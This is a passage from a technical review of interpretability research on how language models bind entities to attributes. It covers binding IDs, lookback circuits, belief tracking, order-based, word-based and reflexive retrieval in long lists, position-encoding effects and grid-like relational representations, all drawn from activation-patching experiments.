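| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
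| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Equally large random sets of heads had an accuracy of at most 0.01. The 72 heads are therefore sufficient for Llama-7B's full performance on this task, though the model answers only two in three questions correctly.

Without group B, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0.02, but the whole model still reached 0.23, so heads outside the circuit must have partly taken over. Group D seems the least important, since the whole model had an accuracy of 0.58 without it.

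Recovering the accuracy also doesn't mean that the researchers correctly identified what the heads carry. When they patched the group B heads that carry the place, the model named the predicted object in at most 38% of cases, even in the variations that should have made no difference. Choosing among seven objects at random would give 14%. The rate may be low partly because they patched only five of the seven heads. But *Mixing Mechanisms* also calls this evidence weak, and attributes part of retrieval to lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which don't depend on order.

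In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues found the same four groups in two other models, CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B. In both models, group B also passes an order index to group A.

### What fine-tuning changed

Training on arithmetic, an unrelated task, raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82. The table suggests that the trained models still rely largely on the original circuit, and patching showed that each group of heads still has the same function.

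To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched between models instead of between texts. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same text and copied the outputs of particular heads from Goat into Llama. Copying group A's outputs was enough to raise Llama to Goat's accuracy, and copying group B's also helped considerably. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. The patches could work only because training had left this information in a form that Llama's later layers could use.

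The researchers also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat and found 175 heads in each, including 54 of the 72 in Llama's circuit. They concluded that fine-tuning adds components. That conclusion is less secure, because they started with the 200 highest-scoring heads in these models but only 90 in Llama, and then removed those that contributed little. Goat's larger circuit also works in the original Llama, where its accuracy of 0.77 exceeds that of the whole model, so at least some of the additional heads were probably useful before fine-tuning.

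### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash and colleagues, describes a general pattern behind this kind of retrieval, called a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information, the *source*, to two places. It stores one copy, the *address*, at an earlier token next to the *payload*, the information it may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token where the model needs the payload. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and retrieves the payload as a value.

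This arrangement suits a model that reads from left to right and reaches the question only after the text. The model can store addresses as it reads and use them when the question comes, instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

Take again the story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, the model answers it with two lookbacks:

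1. The order indices of Carla and the cup, which the model copied to the token "coffee" while reading, are the address. The coffee's own index is the payload.
2. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their indices to the words in the question and then to the last token. These copies are the pointer.
3. Attention matches the pointer with the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
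4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the coffee's own index, and this time the payload is the word "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The last step looks redundant, because it leads back to a token that the model has already found. The reason for including it is an experiment on the last token of the prompt, a colon, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers took the activation at the colon from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and put it into the original story:

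| Layers patched | Answer | What the activation contains |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "First drink" |
| After 56 | tea | The word itself |

The correct answer is "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the other, so "beer" makes sense only if the patched activation refers to the first drink and the model then looks up the first drink in the story it is processing. The effect was consistent across these layers, and from layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. The answer lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

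The evidence for the earlier steps comes from the experiments that swapped order indices at the characters and containers (layers 20 to 34) and at the drinks (layers 33 to 38). The information therefore appears across the model's 80 layers in roughly the order that the account requires.

The researchers got the same pattern of results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these three models because, of 15 models, only these answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both in these stories and in versions where one character can watch the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% and 31% correctly, respectively. All the patching used stories that the model had answered correctly, so the success rates describe only how the model works when it succeeds.

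With only two drinks, "beer" is also the only wrong answer in the story, so an activation that meant "the other drink" would have had the same effect as one that meant "the first drink". Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with three characters, containers and drinks, and found the same mechanism, but only in Qwen. Of this evidence, only the box circuit comes from longer lists, and there the order index predicted the answers much less well.

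### Binding vectors as addresses and pointers

A binding ID can serve as both the address and the pointer. In the example with Alice and Bob, the model would store the second pair's ID next to "Thailand" as an address. When asked about Bob, it would copy the same ID to the last token as a pointer.

The additive formula shows what attention would then have to do. Leaving out rotary embeddings, the match between the last token's activation $x_q$ and a country's activation $x_s$ is

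$$(W_q x_q)^\top (W_k x_s) = x_q^\top H x_s, \qquad H = W_q^\top W_k.$$

If the last token contains a pointer $p(k)$ to pair $k$, and the country's activation is $f_A(a) + b_A(k')$, the pointer contributes

$$p(k)^\top H\, b_A(k') + p(k)^\top H\, f_A(a).$$

The first term compares the two IDs and should be largest when $k = k'$. The second depends on the country and would make the head favour some countries regardless of who lives there. A head can therefore match IDs reliably only if it largely ignores the directions that represent the country.

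This also explains the results of the mean interventions. Swapping the countries' labels swaps the addresses. Swapping the names' labels changes the source but leaves the frozen addresses as they were. The pointer changes with the source because the model computes the question's activations after the swap. Either swap alone makes the pointer for Bob match France, while doing both restores the original match.

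The box texts fit this account less well. Each object comes before its box, so the model can't copy the box's index to the object, and their indices can match only if the model numbers objects and boxes separately. Group A's search for "apple" corresponds to the answer lookback, which uses the object's index as the address. The binding step happens at the box label, after the model has read both the object and the box.

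*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* provides more direct evidence that attention heads match binding IDs. Changing the IDs in the queries and keys of heads that handle updated bindings redirected attention to the corresponding object. In Gemma models, both queries and keys clearly contained the IDs, but in Llama models mainly the keys did.

The same idea appears outside research on binding. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes "retrieval heads" that match abstract variables in their queries and keys, then fetch the associated words. It compares this to dereferencing in programming, which means using a pointer to get the data stored at a location in memory.

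However, similar lookbacks can use different vectors. When Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, the pointer at the last token took effect in almost the same layers, 33 to 51, but occupied a substantially different subspace. A pointer direction found in one kind of story may therefore not work in another. This is consistent with the successful transfer of binding vectors between tasks, because those vectors came from the names and attributes in the text rather than the last token.

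### When one character sees what another does

So far, asking what Carla believes has been the same as asking what she did. Asking what Bob believes Carla's cup contains makes the stories a test of belief. Under the instructions, the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing, so that is the right answer about Bob unless the story adds that he can observe Carla's actions.

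Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these cases. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom a *visibility ID*, leaves one copy there as an address and sends another to the question as a pointer. They tested this by patching from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checking whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink:

- Patching the sentences about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23.
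- Patching the question and the last tokens worked after layer 31.
- Patching both worked from layer 10 onwards.

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch alone was enough. A lookback would produce this result, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The result would be harder to explain if the model moved the information from one token to the next, since the information would then always be in one place or the other.

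It is less certain what this lookback retrieves. Blocking attention between sentences suggested that the payload is the order index of the character being watched, but the researchers couldn't establish this with two characters. They couldn't extend the test to three because none of the three models could reliably answer the visibility questions with that many.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studies beliefs that have become false. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. To answer where Alice would look for the truck, the model has to retrieve the old location. The paper compares this task with questions about a photograph of the truck taken before the move, and with Python programs in which one variable keeps a copy of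 a list that later changes.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and mostly different heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. The first set was similar in all three tasks. Adding the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs to these heads shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than the difference computed from beliefs did. The model apparently doesn't need a special mechanism for beliefs here, although the experiment can't rule one out.

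Sahin and colleagues also measured where the retrieval heads attended. They computed the average difference between the last-token activations for false and true beliefs, multiplied it by four, and subtracted it from the activations for false beliefs. The heads in layers 42 to 46 then attended more to Juniper Lane than to Elm Avenue. Adding the difference to the activations for true beliefs had the opposite effect. When the researchers transferred only the altered queries to an otherwise unchanged model, its preference shifted in the same direction, but less. So the signal affects the answer partly by changing where the heads attend, as a pointer would.

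This pointer seems to refer to the old value, not the first place mentioned. These are the same in the stories, but the Python programs vary them separately. In those programs, the activations of the earlier heads grouped mainly by whether the variable was a copy. Sahin and colleagues suggest that such a signal selects the old or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the token. They caution that with only two locations, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias in the queries towards one location. Distinguishing them would require at least three plausible locations, or a story in which Alice and Bob each remember a different one.

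## What happens when the text lists many entities?

Most of the evidence so far comes from texts with two or three pairs. Llama-7B's box task had seven objects, and there the order index predicted at most 38% of the patched answers. *Mixing Mechanisms* extends the lists to 20 groups, where a *group* is the set of things that one clause ties together. In the box task, a group is a pair, such as a toy and Box B. In nine other tasks, a group has three members, as in "John put the medicine in the office". Each question asks for one member of a group and names the others, as in "What did Mary put in the kitchen?" The requested member can be the first, second or third in its clause, whereas Feng and Steinhardt's questions always asked for an attribute that came after its entity.

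The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did the box task and a task about musicians, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in a conference talk on the same work, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy stayed above 98% as the number of groups grew. But the models relied less and less on order to find the answer.

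### Three ways to find the answer

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Just before it retrieves the answer, the model has a pointer at the last token, as in a lookback. This pointer could refer to the answer in three ways:

- In the *positional mechanism*, the pointer is the order index of the group. It means "fourth group", and the model takes the answer from there. Despite the name, token position plays no part.
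- In the *lexical mechanism*, the pointer is the word in the question. It means "Tim", and the model takes the answer from the group that contains Tim.
- In the *reflexive mechanism*, the pointer comes from the answer's own token, "tea", and leads back to that token.

A model reads from left to right, so information only moves forward through the text. This is why the reflexive mechanism makes sense, even though it seems to require the model to locate the answer before looking for it. The lexical mechanism works well for the question "What does Tim love?" because the activation at "tea" can contain a copy of the name "Tim", which serves as an address. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text. The activation at "Tim" therefore can't contain the word "tea", so a search for "tea" can't lead there directly.

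The model can get around this in three steps:

1. While reading the text, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to the token "tea".
2. When "tea" appears in the question, the model looks up the earlier "tea" and retrieves the pointer.
3. It passes the pointer to the last token, where attention follows it back to "Tim".

The model could also answer this question using an order index, because the activation at "Tim" can contain "fourth". The reflexive mechanism is therefore necessary only when the order index is too unreliable.

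### One patch, four possible answers

In an ordinary text, all three pointers lead to the same word, so the model's answers don't reveal which one it used. The researchers designed a second text that makes them disagree:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

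They ran the model on the source, saved the activation at the last token, and put it into the run on the original. They patched the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, which is layer 18 in Gemma 2 2B. In the source, Ann is in the second group and loves pie, so the answer to the original question should depend on what the activation contains:

| Content of the patched activation | Answer |
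|---|---|
| "Second group" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

In the main experiments, the texts had 20 groups, and the three pointers could refer to any of them independently.

### Strong at the ends, weak in the middle

When the patched order index referred to the first or last group, it almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism correctly predicted only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others fitted the lexical or reflexive mechanism, but some fitted none of the three. These unexplained answers mostly came from groups close to the one the index referred to. For example, an index for the tenth group might lead to an answer from the ninth or twelfth. The 20% figure understates the influence of order because it counts only exact matches.

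Which mechanism compensates depends on the answer's position in its group. If the answer comes last, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism, because it can store the names of the earlier members at the answer's token. If the answer comes first, there are no earlier names to store there, so the model relies on the reflexive mechanism instead. If the answer is second of three, the question names one member before it and one after it, and the model uses both mechanisms about equally.

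The pattern was similar in all nine models, although order was more effective in the larger Qwen models. The pattern also held when the researchers varied the wording from clause to clause, using phrases such as "was left in" and "ended up in".

One reason for the weakness seems to be that the activations for middle groups resemble one another. When the researchers trained probes to predict the order index, the first and last groups were easy to identify, while those in the middle overlapped. The overlap increased with the number of groups.

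Zhou offers a geometric explanation, based on the idea that each order index has its own point in activation space. A question moves the activation to one of these points, with some random error, and the model then reads the fact whose point is nearest. If $d$ is the distance from the intended point to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma$ is the size of the error in any direction, then

$$P(\text{correct fact}) \le 1 - \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

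where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. For $d = 4\sigma$ the limit is about 98%, but for $d = \sigma$ it is only 69%. Zhou found that the points for later facts crowd together and that the first fact is the easiest to reach.

Crowding among later facts would not explain why the last group is also easy, but a simple addition to Zhou's model might. If the points lie in a row, the first and last have only one neighbour each, while the others have two. With equal spacing of $d = \sigma$, the model would read the correct fact 69% of the time at either end and 38% of the time in between.

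### More groups or more text?

A text with 20 groups is also longer than one with three, so length alone might have weakened the order index. To check, the researchers added filler to shorter lists until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens, at least at these lengths.

They then wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups in a 20-group text. In Gemma 2 2B on the box task, the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the text became ten times longer. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism had less influence, and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable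 order information for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

The researchers suggest that this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably. With a weaker lexical signal, the model would rely more on an order signal that was already imprecise. But the experiment measured how patches redirect answers, not how often the model answers incorrectly on such texts, so it doesn't show that this combination causes the errors.

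Tang and colleagues found that when a text describes removing an object from one box, Gemma models also give lower scores to objects in other boxes. This effect was weaker when the question concerned a box in the middle, which suggests that models use an imprecise order index for removals too. The effect of position largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples, so the form of the prompt may also matter.

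### A pointer or the answer itself?

In the Ann and Tim example, the reflexive pointer leads to "pie", which is also the correct answer in the source. If the model outputs "pie" after the patch, the activation could have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it.

To distinguish a finished answer from a pointer, the researchers changed the source so that Ann loved cod, which the original text doesn't mention. A finished answer should have made the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have had no matching token in the original. The model didn't output "cod" but used the order index instead, answering from the second group or one nearby. The same happened when they tested the lexical mechanism by replacing Ann in the source with Max, a name that doesn't occur in the original.

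The last token contains a pointer to a word at one layer and the word itself at the next. When the researchers patched the later layer, the model gave the answer from the source even though the original text did not contain it, so models do not simply avoid answers that are missing from the text. The researchers also went back to a source whose answer appears in the original and blocked attention from the last token to that word. The word disappeared from the model's answers when they patched the earlier layer, but it returned when they patched the later one, where the block no longer mattered.

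Zhou's experiments with lists of four facts support this. Zhou replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from another text whose question was about a different fact. The models then often used the other text's order index to select an answer from the original text. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72% and Llama-3.1-8B in 51%. The models rarely gave the other text's answer.

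*Mixing Mechanisms* traced the pointer's route by blocking attention between particular tokens, starting with the last token and the word the question asks about, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?"

| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| From the last token to "medicine" in the question | 37% |
| From the last token to "medicine" and the next token | 8% |
| From the last token to the next token only | 97% |

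Most of the information evidently passes through the word in the question, and the token after it holds a partial copy. Blocking "medicine" from the last token, and from the next token so that no copy could form, reduced accuracy to 6%.

The researchers next blocked attention from the word in the question to the list. When the answer came first in its group, as it must for the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% once the word could not attend to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the word to every member of every group, in all layers.

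This difference fits how the two mechanisms work. A lexical pointer is just the word in the question, whereas the model has to retrieve a reflexive pointer from the text before it can use it. Patches to the group members also support this explanation. The activations there carry usable reflexive information in layers 6 to 12, but positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19, as we would expect if the reflexive mechanism needs an extra step early on.

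### A formula for the mixture

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives group $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer are $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The order signal is a bell curve $\mathcal N$ centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each affect one group only. Their weights can differ from place to place in the list. The spread of the bell curve depends on where it is centred:

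$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. This allows the curve to be wide in the middle of the list and narrower towards the ends. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Take the patched example again, where $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$, and suppose that the weights are 5 for order, 2 for the lexical signal and 1 for the reflexive signal. These numbers are invented, but they show how the spread determines the answer:

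| | ale (lexical) | jam (positional) | pie (reflexive) | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, spread 0.5 | 2.54 | 3.99 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Probability, spread 0.5 | 18% | 75% | 6% | 1% |
| Score, spread 2 | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 0.60 |
| Probability, spread 2 | 62% | 9% | 23% | 6% |

With a spread of 0.5, the curve has a height of 0.80 at the second group, so the order signal adds 5 × 0.80 ≈ 3.99 to the score of "jam". With a spread of 2, the height is 0.20 and the signal adds only 1.00, because the curve distributes the same weight of 5 over more groups. In this example, the model switches from "jam" to "ale" at a spread of about 0.67.

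The formula also suggests that accuracy stays high in ordinary texts because the pointers agree there, so their signals add up. If all three refer to the third group and the spread is 2, that group gets a probability of 89% with the same weights, compared with 29% from the order signal alone. When the researchers tested Gemma 2 2B with two mechanisms pointing to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer.

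To fit the formula, they ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three indices and averaged the resulting probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their measure of fit is the *Jensen–Shannon similarity*, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. For Gemma 2 2B on the music task, the results were:

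| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mixture without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mixture without lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mixture without reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order alone, exact group only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

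On average, the mixture scores 0.95, order alone 0.44, and a uniform guess 0.50. Order alone scores below guessing because its rule puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit when the model names a neighbouring group, even though these near misses are a sign that order matters. When the rule spreads its probability in a bell curve instead, order alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. The results are strong evidence against a precise order index as the only mechanism, but they don't show that order is useless in long lists.

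Removing one signal at a time confirms that which signals matter depends on the answer's place in its group. The lexical signal hardly matters when the answer comes first, and the reflexive signal hardly matters when the answer comes last.

The fit covers only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on the music task and a similar task about sport. The mixture scored at least 0.92 in all four cases. The formula leaves out some interactions that the researchers observed. For example, the lexical signal became stronger and the order signal weaker when the two signals referred to nearby groups, but the formula's weights don't depend on the distance between those groups. The formula also describes averages over many texts. A model that used order in some texts and words in others could produce the same averages as one that combined both every time.

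### Order and words in the same attention heads

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examines the match between queries and keys directly and gives evidence that the signals combine within a single text. The texts had nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to say which box held a given object. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nine attention heads attended to the correct box often enough to be worth studying.

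The method compares keys that match the question in one respect with keys that don't. Let $q$ be the query at the last token, $k_+$ the key at a box that matches and $k_-$ the key at a box that doesn't. The researchers calculated

$$\Delta C = \mathbb E[q k_+^\top] - \mathbb E[q k_-^\top],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over many texts and each $qk^\top$ is a table of all the products of a number in the query and a number in the key. Whatever is the same in both averages cancels. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking such a table into its main directions, then shows which directions in the queries and keys produce the match.

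The researchers isolated order by asking about the same object in every text, shuffling the list, and comparing the box in the right place with the others. They isolated the lexical signal by keeping the box and its place the same but replacing the object, for example "jam" with "pen". Order usually took up two or three directions, and the lexical signal nine or ten.

They then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping only the order part or only the lexical part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. So the heads use both signals, and neither fully determines where they attend.

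The small number of order directions may also help explain the weakness in the middle of the list. This number levelled off as the researchers used more objects to compute the directions, so a longer list has to fit more positions into the same few directions. Neighbouring positions would then be closer together, unless the model also increased the overall range.

Since a query can be split into parts, so can its match with a key:

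$$q^\top k = q_{\text{order}}^\top k + q_{\text{lex}}^\top k + q_{\text{rest}}^\top k.$$

In the paper's worked example, both signals contributed to the same head's scores in the same text. The lexical part was usually larger, and much of the scores remained unexplained. The researchers did not look for a reflexive signal, but the lexical mechanism should be enough because the box comes after the object in their texts.

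### Models that encode position differently

The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use the same kind of rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding from layer to layer. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, most layers attend only to the nearest 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the rest, which can attend to the whole text, use a different version of the rotations. SmolLM3 and Command R7B have some layers with no position encoding.

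Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 models, including nine of these hybrids. They again used 20 groups, with 1,000 samples for each of 29 combinations of task and question. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Position encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Standard | 46% | 8% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
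| Llama-3.1 8B | Standard | 24% | 23% | 17% | 27% | 8% |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 22% | 24% | 18% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Hybrid | 21% | 20% | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 17% | 33% | 28% | 19% | 3% |

Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in every standard model and in none of the hybrids. The two groups are not sharply divided, though. Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B are very similar, and in nine of the 13 standard models the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together had a larger share than the positional one. If the answers that fall outside the three mechanisms again cluster near the order index, these figures underestimate the influence of order.

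Models from different companies differ in many ways besides position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also examined three small models, each with 665 million parameters, that other researchers had trained in the same way. The first had rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer. In the second, every other layer could attend to only 128 tokens. The third was like the second but had no position encoding in the layers with full attention.

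| | Positional share | Lexical share | Order index, probe accuracy | Object in the box, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary throughout | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Short windows, rotary throughout | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Short windows, rotary only there | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Short windows alone did not reduce the use of order, but removing position encoding from the other layers roughly halved it. Probes of the activation at each box label found that the model without position encoding in those layers represented the order index less clearly but the object just as well. Enouen and Galhotra propose that a model with a poor order index learns to rely on words instead. This is plausible, but a probe can't show that the poorer index caused the shift.

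The shift may help users on some tasks and hurt them on others. On a test that required returning all the numbers stored under one key, the model with rotary embeddings only in short windows scored 80.8%, while the fully rotary one scored 35.0%. But on a test that required choosing among four keys that shared two of their four words, it scored 57.4%, while the fully rotary one scored 84.6%. Similar words should be a problem for a model that relies on words to find the answer. However, the model with short windows and rotary embeddings throughout scored only 75.4% on the second test, even though its mixture of mechanisms is similar to the fully rotary model's, so the mixture can't explain every difference.

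### How far the binding ID account reaches

Of the three mechanisms, only the positional one uses a label like a binding ID. The other two, lexical addresses and reflexive pointers, depend on particular words, so Feng and Steinhardt's account can't fully describe how models retrieve answers from long lists.

Their results for short lists still hold. When they exchanged the labels of France and Thailand in LLaMA-30b, they used averages over many texts, so particular names cancelled out. If the activation at "France" had contained a copy of Alice's name, that copy would have stayed in place and kept leading the model to the right answer. But accuracy fell almost to zero, so any such copies had little influence. This fits the findings of *Mixing Mechanisms*, since a list of two pairs has no middle positions.

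The test that put Italy in the place of France is less conclusive than it seemed. LLaMA-30b answered Rome for Alice, which suggested that it did not use a copy of Carol's name at "Italy". But in the test with Max, a model that normally relies on names used order instead when the name had no match. LLaMA-30b could have done the same, because a search for Alice would not have matched Carol. The exchange of labels is better evidence that names mattered little.

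The account also gives a possible reason why the positional mechanism weakens. In Feng and Steinhardt's grid experiment, the model could no longer distinguish two pairs when their labels were too close together. Probes suggest that the labels in the middle of a long list are close together, which would explain why the model confuses neighbouring groups there.

Exchanging the labels of the tenth and eleventh pairs in a list of 20 would test the account where it is weakest. The two labels would probably be so similar that exchanging them would change little, and any names stored at the attributes would still lead the model to the original answers. The exchange should therefore reverse far fewer answers than it did in CAPITALS. Exchanging the labels of the first and last pairs should still work well.

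## How are several facts about one entity kept apart?

Suppose a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If an attribute shares only a label with its entity, "Austin" and "Berlin" both carry Jose's label, and the model would have to guess which city answers a question about where Jose lives. Feng and Steinhardt's three-term sentences didn't raise this problem, because two labels were enough to tell them apart. Here the model also needs to represent which city goes with "born in" and which with "lives in".

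### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui propose in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that an attribute's activation contains two indices, one for its entity and one for the relation between them. Both follow the order in which the text introduces things, so each attribute has its own cell in a grid:

| | Born in (relation 1) | Lives in (relation 2) |
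|---|---|---|
| Sean (entity 1) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose (entity 2) | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers generated texts in five domains, such as cities, jobs and products. Each text had three entities, four relations and twelve attributes. In the city domain, for example, each person was born in one city, lives in another, loves a third and dislikes a fourth. To vary the wording, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the facts as short stories, 1,000 per domain.

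They then collected the activations at the attributes in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and applied *partial least squares regression*. Unlike principal component analysis, which the same researchers had used to find the order direction, this method looks for directions along which the activations vary together with something the researchers specify, in this case the two indices. If $H$ is the table of activations and $Y$ the table of index pairs, the first direction $w$ is the one that gives the largest value of

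$$\text{Cov}(Hw,\, Yc), \qquad \|w\| = \|c\| = 1,$$

where $c$ weights the two indices. The method then removes what this direction explains and looks for the next.

Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. Along the first two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction separating the entities and the other separating the relations. The fit was best in the middle layers of both models.

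The regression was set up to find the indices, so the model might still never use the grid. The researchers tested whether it does by moving attributes around within the grid.

### Moving an attribute from cell to cell

A direct prompt such as "Jose is now living in" would let the model find a similar phrase in the text and copy the next word. The researchers therefore used a prompt with an example: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to infer from "Perm" that the question is about where people live.

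They sampled 10,000 points $p$ across the plane of the grid and shifted the activation $h$ of an attribute in the text towards each of them:

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^\top (p - Wh),$$

where $W$ gives the activation's coordinates in the grid and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. (The paper gives $\alpha$ as −0.4, which taken literally would push the activation away from $p$, so the sign is probably a misprint or a different convention.) At each point they recorded the attribute's score as an answer. The plane divided into regions, one for each cell. An attribute scored highest near the centre of its own region, and its score fell smoothly as it moved away. A few cells were missing from the map, apparently because they overlap when only two dimensions are used.

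This suggests that the model can find "Berlin" only if it is in Jose's "lives in" cell. The researchers also changed the question while leaving the text alone. When they raised the relation index at the example's attribute, the score of the original answer fell and that of the answer in the next column rose. Raising the entity index at the name in the question had the corresponding effect, as did changing either index at the last token. The model therefore seems to build a pointer from two parts of the question, taking the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". However, the researchers report average scores, not how often the answer changed.

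As a control, they compared two disturbances of the attributes:

$$h + \alpha W^\top W h \qquad\text{and}\qquad h + \alpha W_{\text{rand}}^\top W h.$$

The first exaggerates an attribute's coordinates in the grid, while the second adds the same numbers along random directions. Accuracy fell sharply in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The random directions are a fairly weak control, like the random vectors in the mean interventions. The changes to the question are better evidence, since damage alone would not raise the score of one particular other answer.

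### Does the relation index record order or meaning?

If every story lists birthplace first and home second, the relation index might only be a running count of the cities mentioned for each person. To check, the researchers kept the facts about the first person in place and shuffled or removed some of those about the other two. The grid kept its overall shape. A projection fitted to the altered texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. "Berlin" therefore keeps roughly the same relation index even if the text mentions Jose's home before his birthplace.

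They also wrote texts in 13 irregular patterns. In one, Lee has a birthplace and a home, Rick has a city he loves and one he dislikes, and Ian has a birthplace and a city he dislikes. The fit within each pattern was about 0.95. Projections also carried over between most patterns, but not between the richest ones and the three simplest, in which no two people share a relation. In those simple texts, the relation alone identifies the attribute, so the regression needs only one direction, with no separate one for the entity.

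These tests are evidence against a simple count of attributes, but they can't distinguish the order of relations from their meaning. The templates always introduce "born in" before "lives in", so relation 2 in the city domain always means "lives in". A direction that encodes the relation's meaning would therefore pass every test.

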